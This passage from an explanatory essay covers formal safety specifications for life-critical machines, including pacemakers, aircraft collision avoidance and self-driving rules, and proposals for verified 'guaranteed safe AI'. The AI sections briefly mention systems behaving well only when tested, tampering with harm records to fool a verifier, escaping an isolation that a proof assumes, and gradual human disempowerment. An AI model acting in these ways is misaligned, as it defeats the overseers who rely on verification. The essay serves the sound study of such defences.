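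This proof applies to every pacemaker in the model, including one that never sends a pulse. The requirement "the system causes no death" therefore permits an idle pacemaker, which "nobody dies" ruled out. Comparing the idle pacemaker with one that follows the engineer's rule changes the result. If the heart would miss three times in a row, the patient with the rule-following pacemaker survives and the patient with the idle one dies, so on this comparison idleness causes the death. Both comparisons give 2-safety requirements, and choosing between them means deciding what the manufacturer owes the patient.

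Outside a model, the second execution is always a conjecture, because nobody can observe the same patient in both executions. Rules for assigning blame, such as those for automated driving, avoid the comparison. "Nobody dies after the system has broken one of its rules" is an ordinary safety property, though a death can violate it even if the system's mistake did not cause that death.

### Loss without a moment of harm

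*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses "existential catastrophe" for several endpoints, including extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent human disempowerment. Disempowerment is the permanent loss of people's meaningful influence and of the mechanisms that could restore it. It need not begin with an acute disaster, and counting deaths would not reveal it.

Suppose that a number x measures human influence, starting at 1, and that x falls by 1% each year. After 100 years it is 0.37, and after 500 years it is less than 0.01. No year is noticeably worse than the one before, so there is no discrete bad thing. Several requirements that might seem to forbid this decline do not catch it:

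- "Influence never reaches zero" is a safety property, but the decline satisfies it for ever.
- "Influence never falls by more than 2% in a year" is also a safety property that the decline satisfies, because it judges each year without adding up the losses.
- "Influence does not dwindle towards zero" is violated by the decline, but it is a liveness property, so no finite record shows the violation.

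Adding a threshold makes the requirement a safety property again, and the decline violates it. If x must never fall below 0.5, the violation comes in year 69. With a threshold of 0.9 it comes in year 11, and with 0.1 it comes in year 230. If the threshold is arbitrary, the date of the violation is arbitrary too. Nothing special happens in year 69, so the violation shows that x fell below 0.5 but not that a catastrophe took place.

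An arbitrary threshold also permits any loss that leaves x above it. A system that reduces human influence to 0.5 and holds it there meets the requirement. Someone must also choose what x measures. If x counts only formal voting rights, it can stay at 1 while elected officials lose the ability to change anything.

The point of no return would be a less arbitrary threshold. If people can restore their influence only while x is at least 0.3, the loss becomes permanent below that level. Finding this level requires a model of what people could still do, so the gradual-loss wording would depend on the same knowledge as AG EF. Without that knowledge, a cautious threshold still protects people if it lies above the point of no return, though it also forbids some states from which recovery is possible. Its exact value matters little as long as it is not below the point of no return, because people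 would then cross it only after the loss had become permanent.

Scoring executions lets people postpone choosing a threshold. Suppose an execution's score is the lowest value that x reaches. Whenever the claim that the score is at least v is false, some finite prefix refutes it, so the score is safe in the sense of Henzinger and colleagues. People must still decide which scores they can accept, but a monitor can report the lowest value so far before they agree.

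The table lists the main wordings with their classes and the evidence that would refute each one.

| Wording | Class | What would refute it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No human ever dies | safety | one death |
| Humanity never goes extinct | safety | a state with no humans |
| A recovery follows every collapse | liveness | only an endless execution without recovery |
| Every collapse ends within 100 years | safety | a collapse that lasts longer |
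| Recovery always remains possible | hyperliveness; universally live | a model with a reachable state that has no way back |
| The long-run death rate is at most r | liveness | only an endless record |
| At most N people die in any one year | safety | a year with N + 1 deaths |
| Nobody dies earlier than without the system | 2-safety | two finite runs in the same circumstances, with the person dead only in the run with the system |
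| Every death could also have happened without the system | hyperliveness | a death, and a model with no matching death without the system |
| Influence does not dwindle towards zero | liveness | only an endless decline |
| Influence never falls below a threshold | safety | one state below the threshold |

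## How have safety proofs been used where lives depend on machines?

Engineers who verify life-critical machines rarely try to prove any version of "nobody dies." They instead prove that something a machine can measure, such as the time between heartbeats or the distance between two aircraft, stays within limits, which is usually a plain safety property. How well the proof rules out deaths depends on how closely those limits are linked to preventing death and on what the model leaves out.

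### Pacemakers

A common type of pacemaker works on both the atria and the ventricles of the heart. The atria contract first and fill the ventricles, which then pump the blood out of the heart. *Modeling and Verification of a Dual Chamber Implantable Pacemaker* (Jiang, Pajic and colleagues, 2012) models such a device from the specifications of the manufacturer Boston Scientific. Medical device recalls motivated the work. In the first half of 2010, the US Food and Drug Administration issued 23 recalls of devices that had a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death, and at least six involved software defects.

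The pacemaker model consists of timed automata, which are finite state machines with clocks that measure real time. If the pacemaker senses no atrial beat within 850 milliseconds of the last ventricular beat, it stimulates the atria. If no ventricular beat follows within another 150 milliseconds, it stimulates the ventricles.

The model of the heart is much cruder. Each chamber may beat by itself at any moment between a minimum and a maximum time after its last beat or pulse. With a minimum of zero and no maximum, the model covers every sequence of signals that the pacemaker could receive, including those from a heart that never beats unaided. It also allows behavior that a real heart cannot produce. This does not invalidate a proof, but *Towards the Emulation of the Cardiac Conduction System for Pacemaker Testing* (2016) notes that engineers must check any problem they find against a more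 realistic model.

Jiang and colleagues used the model checker UPPAAL to prove two properties:

- **Lower rate limit:** two successive ventricular events are never more than 1,000 milliseconds apart, which means at least 60 a minute.
- **Upper rate limit:** the pacemaker never stimulates the ventricles within 400 milliseconds of the last ventricular event, so it never drives them faster than 150 beats a minute.

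The lower limit is a bounded response requirement. The upper limit restricts only the pacemaker's own pulses, because a pacemaker can't slow a heart that races by itself.

They then added a feature found in commercial devices, which stops the pacemaker from following the atria while they beat far too fast, as happens at times in some patients. The heart itself filters out most of these beats before they reach the ventricles, but a pacemaker that follows every atrial beat it senses passes many of them on. With the feature added, the device no longer always met the lower rate limit. When it switched back to normal operation, it timed the next ventricular pulse from an atrial beat instead of the last ventricular one, which could delay the pulse by up to 150 milliseconds. The resulting gap of 1,150 milliseconds is unlikely to kill anyone, but the failure shows that a proof for one version of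 a device may not hold for the next.

The feature could also fail to switch. The device ignores atrial signals for 50 milliseconds after each ventricular beat to filter out noise. If an atrial beat falls in this window, the device counts two short intervals as one long one and may never detect the fast rhythm.

The rate limits can't distinguish a heart that races by itself from one that the pacemaker drives too fast, because both can produce the same sequence of beats. To find harm that the pacemaker causes, Jiang and colleagues restricted the heart model to healthy rhythms and checked whether the heart and pacemaker together could still run at the upper limit forever. A requirement about causation needs a comparison of executions with and without the device, which this check approximates.

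In one known fault, a ventricular beat travels backwards to the atria, the pacemaker wrongly registers it as a new atrial beat and stimulates the ventricles again, and the cycle repeats endlessly. The restricted model could not produce this loop because it had no path from the ventricles back to the atria. UPPAAL found the loop only after the researchers added that path. In a follow-up, *Closed-loop Verification of Medical Devices with Model Abstraction and Refinement*, Jiang and colleagues describe the biggest challenge as finding a model complex enough to express the medical requirements and general enough to cover every input.

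Meeting the lower rate limit does not guarantee that the patient stays alive. A pulse counts as a ventricular event whether or not the heart muscle contracts in response, so a patient whose heart responded to none of the pulses could die while the limit was still met. The proof also covers only one setting of the device's timing parameters, because checking every combination was infeasible.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

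Airliners carry a system called TCAS, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The FAA has been developing a successor, ACAS X. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) examined one version of it in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*. The property they used was that two aircraft never have a near mid-air collision, which means coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

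ACAS X chooses its advice from a huge table of scores, which its designers computed by weighing the risk of a collision against the cost of disturbing pilots. The table was too complex to verify directly, so the researchers worked around it:

1. For each piece of advice, such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more", they worked out a safe region. This is a set of positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advice will avoid a near mid-air collision.
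2. They proved with a theorem prover, KeYmaera X, that the regions really are safe. The prover handles hybrid systems, in which discrete decisions interact with continuous motion.
3. They looked up the table's advice at each of its 648 billion stored points and checked whether the point lay in the safe region for that advice. This took a cluster of ten computers about eight days.

The proofs assume that both aircraft, seen from above, fly in straight lines at constant speed, and that the other aircraft, called the intruder, also keeps a constant vertical speed. They also assume that the pilot follows the system's advice. For most advice, the ACAS X specification assumes that the pilot reacts within five seconds and then accelerates up or down at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity or more.

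The pilot's reaction time affects how early ACAS X must give its advice. Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same height and ACAS X tells one pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. The aircraft stays level for five seconds while the pilot reacts, then needs about 5.6 seconds to gain 100 feet. The advice must therefore come at least 10.6 seconds before the horizontal distance shrinks to 500 feet. If the pilot reacted instantly, 5.6 seconds would be enough.

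The first comparison covered the roughly 196 billion points at which ACAS X had not yet given any advice. At about 15 billion of them, the table's advice failed the safety condition although some other advice would have met it. In one example, an aircraft is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute towards an intruder that is 600 feet higher and descending at 1,500 feet per minute. They are 4,000 feet apart and will meet in 20 seconds. If neither changes course, the climbing aircraft will be 560 feet above the intruder by then. The table's advice was "do not climb". A pilot who obeyed at once would level off after gaining about 70 feet, while the intruder would descend to 100 feet above the climbing aircraft's starting height, so they would pass about 30 feet apart. The developers had found the same behaviour in simulations and were already correcting it.

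Most of the 15 billion cases are less alarming, because ACAS X can change its advice. To avoid disturbing the pilot, it often starts with mild advice and strengthens it later if necessary. Jeannin and colleagues therefore derived a second, weaker condition, which requires only that later advice can still prevent the near collision. Depending on the assumed delays and accelerations, between 32 million and 899 million of the 648 billion points failed this condition even though better advice was available.

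In one of these cases, an aircraft is descending at 2,000 feet per minute and an intruder 300 feet above it is descending at 3,000. The table's advice is to maintain the descent. The strongest descent that ACAS X can order is 2,500 feet per minute, so the intruder would still catch up, and a later order to climb would come too late. An immediate order to climb would work, so the table's advice lets the aircraft leave the winning region.

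At another 11 to 14 billion points, no available advice met the weaker condition. Some of these points may already be unsafe whatever the advice, but others may be safe, because the researchers proved only that their conditions are sufficient for safety.

The result does not prove that ACAS X is safe, because the comparison did not cover the scores that the system estimates between stored points, and it assumed perfect knowledge of both aircraft. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, add that earlier analyses severely restricted the intruder's manoeuvres, which limits their guarantees in real encounters. The assumption that pilots obey can also fail. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after TCAS and air traffic control gave conflicting instructions.

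### Neural-network controllers

ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, directs an aircraft to turn left or right. Its table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so developers tried replacing it with 45 small neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five numbers describing the encounter and scores five options: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is necessary. The option with the lowest score becomes the advice.

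In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues set out to prove properties of these networks for whole ranges of inputs, which earlier checks had only sampled with 1.5 million simulated encounters. This is hard because each network has 300 ReLUs, units that pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Fixing every ReLU as either "positive" or "zero" reduces the network to a set of linear equations, which are easy to solve, but there are 2³⁰⁰ ways to fix them. Reluplex starts with the ReLUs unfixed and splits into cases only when it has to.

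The researchers checked ten properties. The first was that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks in about 110 hours and timed out on the other four. Another property failed for one network. When the vertical separation was large and the previous advice was a weak left turn, the network was supposed to advise either "clear of conflict" or another weak left turn, but it could give different advice. The developers planned to retrain it. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, so its proofs were not fully rigorous.

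Modern tools are far faster. They compute upper and lower bounds on each unit's output, and split the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose. Suppose a network outputs ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), where x lies between −1 and 1, and the tool must prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so the first upper bound on the sum is 2, which is too high to prove the claim. The tool then splits the range at 0. On each side, one of the terms is 0, so the sum is at most 1, which completes the proof.

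The ACAS Xu networks have become a standard benchmark. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on 186 combinations of a network and one of the ten properties. Three tools settled all of them, taking at most 116 seconds for each. They proved that the property holds in 139 combinations and found counterexamples in the other 47.

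These networks are tiny by current standards, with 13,000 parameters each. The competition's largest network, an image classifier, has 138 million. For image classifiers, the usual property is that no image very close to a given one receives a different label. Proving this falls far short of proving that anyone is safe. Proofs can be hard even for networks trained to make proofs easier. During the preparation of one benchmark, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 such properties and left 5% undecided.

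The tools also make mistakes. In the main part of the competition, α,β-CROWN returned one incorrect or unsupported answer and the fourth-place tool returned 94. Hardware model checkers must supply a certificate when they report "safe", but the organisers of this competition mention requiring one only as a long-term goal.

### A correct output and a safe flight

Each of the ten ACAS Xu properties is about a single output of a network, but whether aircraft collide depends on the whole flight. For example, Katz and colleagues proved that 42 networks never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead and approaching almost head-on, with each aircraft flying at 960 feet per second or more.

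At those speeds, the two aircraft meet in less than a second. A strong turn changes the heading by 3 degrees per second, so even an instant response would move the aircraft only about 20 feet sideways. If both are at the same height, they can collide even when the network gives the right advice. An output property doesn't show whether the aircraft should have turned ten seconds earlier. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with an analysis of the aircraft's motion to show that following the advice avoids collisions.

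One benchmark in the 2026 competition takes this step for small systems. Its networks combine a controller, a model of how the system moves, and a neural certificate, which is a network that marks out a set of states. The tool has to prove that the set is an inductive invariant and that every state in it meets the safety constraints. Three tools solved all 12 instances. The systems have two to six state variables, and the networks have at most about 4,000 parameters.

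### Automated driving

The best-known formal rules for automated cars are called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) and come from Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua proposed them in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). The rules are meant to ensure that an automated car never causes a crash, though it may still be involved in one.

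Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) requires that a self-driving car never cause a crash, but it doesn't guarantee that the car will never be in one, because no car can guarantee that. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with vehicles on every side, can't escape if one of them swerves into it. In a safety game where other drivers may do anything, a car has no strategy that is sure to avoid a crash from almost any state on a public road. RSS therefore limits what the car must expect other drivers to do. If another driver goes beyond those limits, the resulting crash is that driver's responsibility.

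Testing was not a good alternative. The three researchers estimated that there is about one death per million hours of human driving, and thought the public would expect automated cars to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating this on the road would take about 30 billion miles of driving.

The central rule sets a minimum distance to the car in front:

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

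| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| vᵣ | speed of the rear car | 30 m/s |
| v_f | speed of the front car | 30 m/s |
| ρ | response time of the rear car | 1 s |
| a | highest acceleration of the rear car during the response time | 2 m/s² |
| b | braking that the rear car is sure to achieve | 4 m/s² |
| B | hardest braking of the front car | 8 m/s² |

The formula covers the worst case, in which the front car brakes as hard as it can while the rear car speeds up for the whole response time and then brakes at the gentler rate b. The first three terms are the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last is the distance the front car covers. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. With the illustrative values, the minimum distance is 30 + 1 + 128 − 56.25 = 102.75 metres, or about 3.4 seconds of driving.

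The proof that a car following the rule never hits the car in front is another invariance argument. The invariant is that the rear car could still stop in time if it reacted now. While the distance is greater than d, the rule does not restrict the car. Once the distance falls to d or less, the car must brake at b or more after the response time, which preserves the invariant. Similar rules cover sideways distances, right of way and places with poor visibility. If every car followed them and the assumptions held, cars would never hit each other.

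Much of the criticism concerns the parameters. The rear car in the example would need a gap of only 39 metres if it could be sure of braking at 8 m/s², but 231 metres if it might be on ice and could be sure of only 2 m/s². Other drivers would constantly move into a gap that long. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019), Philip Koopman, Beth Osyk and Jack Weast found that allowing for the worst road surface, slope and brakes can make a car far too cautious, and that safety sometimes can't be guaranteed at all, for instance if conditions change while the car is braking. They propose dividing driving conditions into many small classes, each with its own parameters. The proof then holds within a class, but it is uncertain whether the car has recognised the right one.

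They also extended the formula to cover crashes that happen before the cars have stopped. Suppose the rear car travels at 30 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s², while the front car travels at 20 m/s and can brake at 4 m/s². With no response time, the original formula gives a minimum distance of 6.25 metres. But if both cars brake fully from that distance, the rear car gains 12.5 metres on the front car before their speeds are equal, so it hits the front car even though their stopping distances alone would leave it behind. The original formula is reliable when the front car can brake at least as hard as the rear car.

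RSS also assumes that the measured speeds and distances are correct. If the sensors miss a pedestrian, the car may follow every rule and still kill someone. The original paper proposes giving the car several sensing systems that fail independently, so that each needs far less testing than the whole. The same assumption of independence makes calculated failure rates fragile. Heavy snow, for example, could blind a camera and a laser scanner at once.

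A more basic objection is that a crash can kill people no matter who is to blame. A car guaranteed only to be blameless could still drive into a vehicle that had wrongly pulled out in front of it. A further rule requires the car to avoid any crash it can avoid without causing another, whoever is at fault. This still leaves crashes that the car could not avoid once the danger arose, though a more cautious car might never have got into the situation.

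RSS has influenced standards without becoming a general requirement. IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, lists kinds of assumptions about other road users that developers must consider in their safety models, such as how hard the vehicle in front may brake. It does not set their values or require RSS, so a car can comply with it without keeping the RSS distance.

### What stands in for death

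Any of the four stand-ins can fail without a death, and people can also die while it holds.

| Case | Stand-in | Failure without a death | Death without a failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pacemaker | ventricular events at most 1,000 ms apart | one gap of 1,150 ms | the heart stops responding to pulses |
| ACAS X | no two aircraft within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically | the aircraft pass 30 feet apart | an aircraft flies into a mountain |
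| ACAS Xu networks | the right advice for a range of inputs | wrong advice about a distant intruder | the right advice comes a second before a collision |
| RSS | a safe distance and the prescribed response | a car follows too closely but nothing happens | another driver swerves into the car |

A stand-in for nonfatality is often designed to fail before anyone dies, so that a gap of 1,150 milliseconds or a pass at 30 feet serves as a warning. A stand-in can also be something the machine measures and controls. A pacemaker can time its pulses, but it has no sensor for whether the patient's brain is receiving enough oxygen.

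The property proved for ACAS X is the most closely tied to preventing deaths. Two aircraft can't collide without first coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, so a proof that this never happens also proves that they never collide, as long as the model's assumptions hold. For the pacemaker, doctors have to establish that a heart stimulated 60 times a minute actually beats and keeps the patient alive. The ACAS Xu properties need a second proof about how the aircraft moves before they support any claim about collisions. RSS would prevent all crashes between cars only if every driver followed it, and until then it permits some deaths by design.

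## Can avoiding catastrophe be specified and checked for an AI system acting in the world?

The verified machines described so far each have a narrow job and few possible actions. An AI system that writes software, orders chemicals or advises people can affect the world in ways that nobody has listed. A proof that it avoids catastrophe therefore needs a model of both the system and its surroundings.

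Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose building AI systems around such proofs. David Dalrymple was then at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British funding agency, where he set up a programme called Safeguarded AI to pursue the idea. The proposal has three components, all of which have counterparts in the pacemaker example:

| Component | What it does | Pacemaker example |
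| --- | --- | --- |
| World model | describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings | the eight states and their transitions |
| Safety specification | defines which effects are acceptable | G (c < 3) |
| Verifier | checks the system against the specification, relative to the world model | graph search, or a check of the invariant I |

The AI system does not act on the world directly. It proposes outputs, and only those that pass the verifier take effect.

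Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone is not enough. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. A capable system might also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then. A verifier needs a world model to connect inputs with outcomes. Without one, it can check only which outputs follow which inputs, but whether a piece of advice harms anyone depends on who reads it and what they do next.

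In the formal definition, a policy π chooses the system's actions from its past observations and actions. The world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next, because the modeller may not know the probabilities. The specification ψ gives every pair (π, m) a number between 0 and 1, which the verifier computes or estimates. The system qualifies if this number is in a permissible range. For example, ψ could be the highest probability that the world model allows for a death within a year, with 10⁻⁹ as the limit.

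### Three kinds of guarantee

The strongest guarantee is a proof that no violation can happen in the model. A weaker one is a proven upper bound on the probability of a violation. The weakest is an estimate of that bound that is certain to approach the right value given enough computing time.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, where people can read and check the proof. At level 6, the verifier would cover every possible input if it ran forever. At level 8, a formula also shows how much remains uncovered at any moment. They count only levels 8 to 10 as strong.

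The difference between levels 6 and 8 resembles the difference between liveness and safety. "The estimate eventually becomes accurate" is a liveness property of the sequence of estimates, so nobody can tell from the sequence alone whether today's estimate is accurate. A known limit on the error at each moment works like a deadline, and an operator can act on it.

### Is a safety specification a safety property?

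A safety specification need not be a safety property. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Alpern and Schneider in a footnote only to explain that they do not use "safety" in that strict sense. They use it for the most important requirements of correct behaviour, whatever their logical form. For example, their specification for a household robot includes doing the chores.

Because ψ applies to a whole policy in a whole model, it can also express probability bounds, comparisons with what would otherwise have happened, and hyperproperties. Most of the wordings of "avoiding catastrophe" would therefore fit, including "recovery always remains possible". One restriction is that a system must be able to satisfy the specification completely, so that it has no reason to keep trying to achieve more. This allows "make at least 1,000 doses of the medicine" but rules out "make as many as possible".

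Dalrymple had earlier proposed a more specific kind of requirement in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022). He conjectured that people can find a set of understandable features of finite trajectories in a world model that would make existential safety very likely if kept close to their ideal values. If all the trajectories end after a fixed number of steps, any requirement on them is a safety property, because any violation is irreversible by the last step.

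A fixed horizon removes the difficulties with liveness, but the features then have to account for everything that happens after it. Suppose the horizon is 100 years, and in year 99 an AI system makes extinction unavoidable without killing anyone before year 101. A count of deaths up to the horizon would miss this. The features would have to include early signs that people were losing control of their future, and a proof inside the model cannot show that the list is complete.

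### A definition of harm

Many specifications need a definition of harm. As a starting point, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving each outcome a utility between 0 and 1 and adding a default utility to the model, which represents what is normal in the situation. An event causes harm if the outcome is worse than the default and some alternative event would have led to a better outcome.

Suppose the pacemaker commands nothing at (1, 0), the heart misses twice more, and the patient dies. Let death have utility 0 and survival utility 1. A pulse would have saved the patient, so a better alternative existed. Whether the pacemaker caused harm then depends on the default utility. It did if the default is 1 because the patient was entitled to a working device, but not if the default is 0 because a patient with this heart would normally have died.

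With this definition, somebody has to choose a number for what the manufacturer owes the patient, and others can inspect that choice. The definition doesn't determine what the number should be, a question that the comparison between an idle pacemaker and a working one also left open. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that applying the definition in a complex world model would be a challenge, "to put it mildly".

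### A bound on the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers the case where nobody knows which world model is right. It studies a verifier that has many candidate models, called theories. Harm either occurs (H = 1) or doesn't (H = 0), and every theory gives a probability of harm for each action the system considers. The verifier should reject an action if this probability is too high under the true theory.

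They compare the theories to a committee of experts, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. Averaging their predictions fails if the right expert is in a small minority. Using the most pessimistic prediction is safe, but a single far-fetched theory could then block every action. The proposed verifier therefore uses the most pessimistic prediction among the theories that are still plausible.

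Plausibility comes from Bayesian inference. Each theory starts with a prior probability, and the data raise or lower it to give a posterior probability. The verifier ranks the theories by their posteriors. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. Let P(τ*) be the prior probability of the true theory τ*, and choose an α smaller than δ × P(τ*). Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

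P(H = 1 under τ*) ≤ the highest P(H = 1 under τ) among the theories τ that the verifier keeps

and that this holds for all actions at all times at once.

For example, suppose an AI system recommends a drug. Three theories about the drug started with equal priors of 1/3, and the data have since changed their probabilities. (The numbers are invented.)

| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability of harm under the theory |
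| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 9% | 5% |
| C | 1% | 80% |

The average probability of harm, weighted by the posteriors, is about 1.3%. If a δ of 5% is acceptable, α can be 0.016. Theory C then drops out because its posterior of 1% is below α, and the bound is 5%. If δ has to be 1%, α must be below 0.0034, so C stays and the bound rises to 80%. The verifier would then probably reject the drug, even though the data make theory C very unlikely.

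The guarantee holds only if the true theory is among the candidates, its prior is known well enough to choose α, and the verifier has exact posteriors, which a real system could only approximate. With a million equally likely theories and a δ of 5%, α has to be below 5 × 10⁻⁸, so even theories that the data have almost ruled out can stay in the set.

Bengio and colleagues prove a simpler bound for observations that are independent and come from the same distribution. It uses a single cautious theory, the one with the highest product of posterior probability and probability of harm. The bound holds once there are enough observations, but the theorem doesn't specify how many, so nobody can tell whether the data are sufficient. The bound also assumes independence, which is unrealistic for an AI system whose actions affect what it observes.

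Each bound applies to one action, so it does not limit the total risk unless the number of actions is limited too.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a small game. At each of up to 25 steps, a program chooses one of ten actions and receives a random reward. A hidden string of ten bits determines the average reward of each action, so the program has 1,024 possible strings to consider. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the game explodes and the program "dies". Because the program favors actions with high rewards, pursuing its goal makes an explosion more likely.

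Over 10,000 games, the verifier with α close to 0 rejected almost every action, and the program rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, the verifier usually underestimated the danger of actions that really had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. It seldom intervened, and deaths were frequent. With α in the middle of the range, it did about as well as a verifier that used the weighted average of all the theories.

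The theorem is of little help here. The true string has a prior of 1/1,024, so a δ of 5% requires an α below 0.00005, which is at the cautious end of the range. When the verifier rejected every action, the game ended, which is not an option for a pacemaker.

The game also leaves out a problem that the paper discusses separately. An AI system usually learns about harm from records, and it could tamper with them. Consider two theories, one in which H = 1 when harm happens and another in which H = 1 when somebody records harm. Both fit the data equally well while the records are accurate. A verifier with a small enough α is very likely to keep both, so it can block the first attempt at tampering if tampering is a harm under the first theory. Once an attempt has succeeded, the false records count as evidence for the wrong theory.

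### Does anyone have a good enough model of the world?

In 2024 Andrew Dickson objected that proofs are about systems of symbols, and that nobody has a complete symbolic model of biology or society. He argued that predicting what a new virus does to people would require simulating an entire human body in molecular detail. The human body has about 36 trillion cells, and one of the most advanced simulations of 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell.

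Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI proposal, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be incomplete as long as it is sound, meaning that everything it implies is true. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. To show that a virus can't infect people, Ammann would compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells, and check whether any pair could let the virus in. The check involves only a patch of cell membrane 100 nanometres in radius. It would wrongly reject some gene therapies, since they also have to enter cells.

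This is a good answer to the demand for a complete simulation, but it replaces "nobody dies" with another stand-in, "this virus cannot enter a human cell". A DNA sequence can also do harm by other routes, for instance if somebody inserts it into cells with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. The guarantee also depends on the model being sound, which only experiments can show. If the model leaves out one way for a virus to enter a cell, people can still become infected even though the proof is valid.

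Soundness also makes a system more cautious, just as a coarser model makes a shield block more actions. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people the way the pacemaker example models the heart, by allowing a whole set of behaviours and checking the system against each one. If the model allows people to misuse any advice, an adviser passes the check only if it never says anything.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible, but this inference needs further support.

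A verifier needs a more complete model of the world than a system planning a catastrophe does, because the verifier's model must cover every way an output could kill people, while the planner only has to find one plan that works. Even if a neural network contains an accurate model, the people who have to audit it may not be able to read it.

Their stronger reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Engineers can also include the chance of model error in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a requirement proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 10⁻⁶, this bound is 99.9% for 1,000 steps but only 37% for a million, which takes less than 12 days at one step per second. Engineers have to get the value of ε from observation.

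This is one reason to prefer guarantees for short periods. Ammann describes a design that pairs a powerful controller with a simple backup. The verifier checks only that the backup could still take over safely within the next few steps. The method relies on the same idea as a shield, and it works only if the backup can keep the system safe after it takes over. A monitor can also trigger the switch to the backup when it detects something the model rules out, though the harm may have begun by then.

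The arrangement assumes that the AI system cannot get around the verifier. If supposedly isolated agents found a way onto the internet, a proof that assumes their isolation would not cover what they did next.

Ammann accepts that the approach has limits. It suits power grids and supply chains, where the science is solid and the outcome rarely depends on what one person does. Ammann does not expect it to produce safe chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. It is also meant for AI systems that cannot discover and exploit new physical principles, because a world model would not contain those principles.

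### Safe but useless

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute uses a far more permissive standard, calling an artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe if deploying it carries at most a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Because of the words "at most", the standard is a safety property in the sense that Katoen and colleagues define for probabilistic systems.

Soares sets the limit so high because he thinks the hard part is making disaster less than nearly certain. He compares this to finding a circuit that gives the right answer 51% of the time, which engineers can then easily improve. The comparison is imperfect because people can make such a circuit reliable by running it thousands of times and taking the majority answer, but they can't do that with a deployment that may kill a billion people.

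More importantly, he argues that safety alone is easy, because people can already build AI systems that are too weak to destroy the world. The difficulty is building one that is safe and can also do something that matters. Proponents of guaranteed safe AI share this worry, and one of them has said the approach is most likely to fail by producing a system that does nothing.

A specification can also require the system to finish its task, so that a system that does nothing fails to meet it. Ammann calls this a reach-avoid problem, in which the system has to reach a goal while staying out of forbidden states. In temporal logic this is "safe U done", which, like other until formulas, is generally neither a safety nor a liveness property. Adding a deadline makes it a safety property, and a system that does nothing violates it when the deadline passes.

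### Safety as a fact about the world

Some critics argue that safety can't be proved at all, because safety is a fact about the world and proofs are about mathematical objects. They often cite the engineer Nancy Leveson, who argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) that safety belongs to a whole system, including the people who operate and manage it. Accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification.

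Leveson gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, which was lost in 1999. Its legs probably produced a false touchdown signal as they unfolded, causing the software to shut off the engines while the craft was still above the surface. A proof that the software handled touchdown signals correctly would not have prevented the loss, but a proof about the legs, software and engines together might have, though only if someone had thought to include the false signal.

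The critics are right that no proof can establish that a real system is safe, but a proof can usefully establish that no execution is fatal if the world behaves as the model describes. Dalrymple and colleagues partly agree with Leveson, since they recommend defining safety for a whole vehicle instead of for its image recognition. Their approach helps less when an accident depends on a manager who keeps postponing maintenance, because nobody has a sound model of how managers behave.

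### Safety cases

Engineers judging a whole system often write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to the British nuclear industry, which formally introduced it in 1965. "Acceptably safe" allows for some risk, so the claim is closer to a bound on the probability of harm than to a guarantee that nobody dies.

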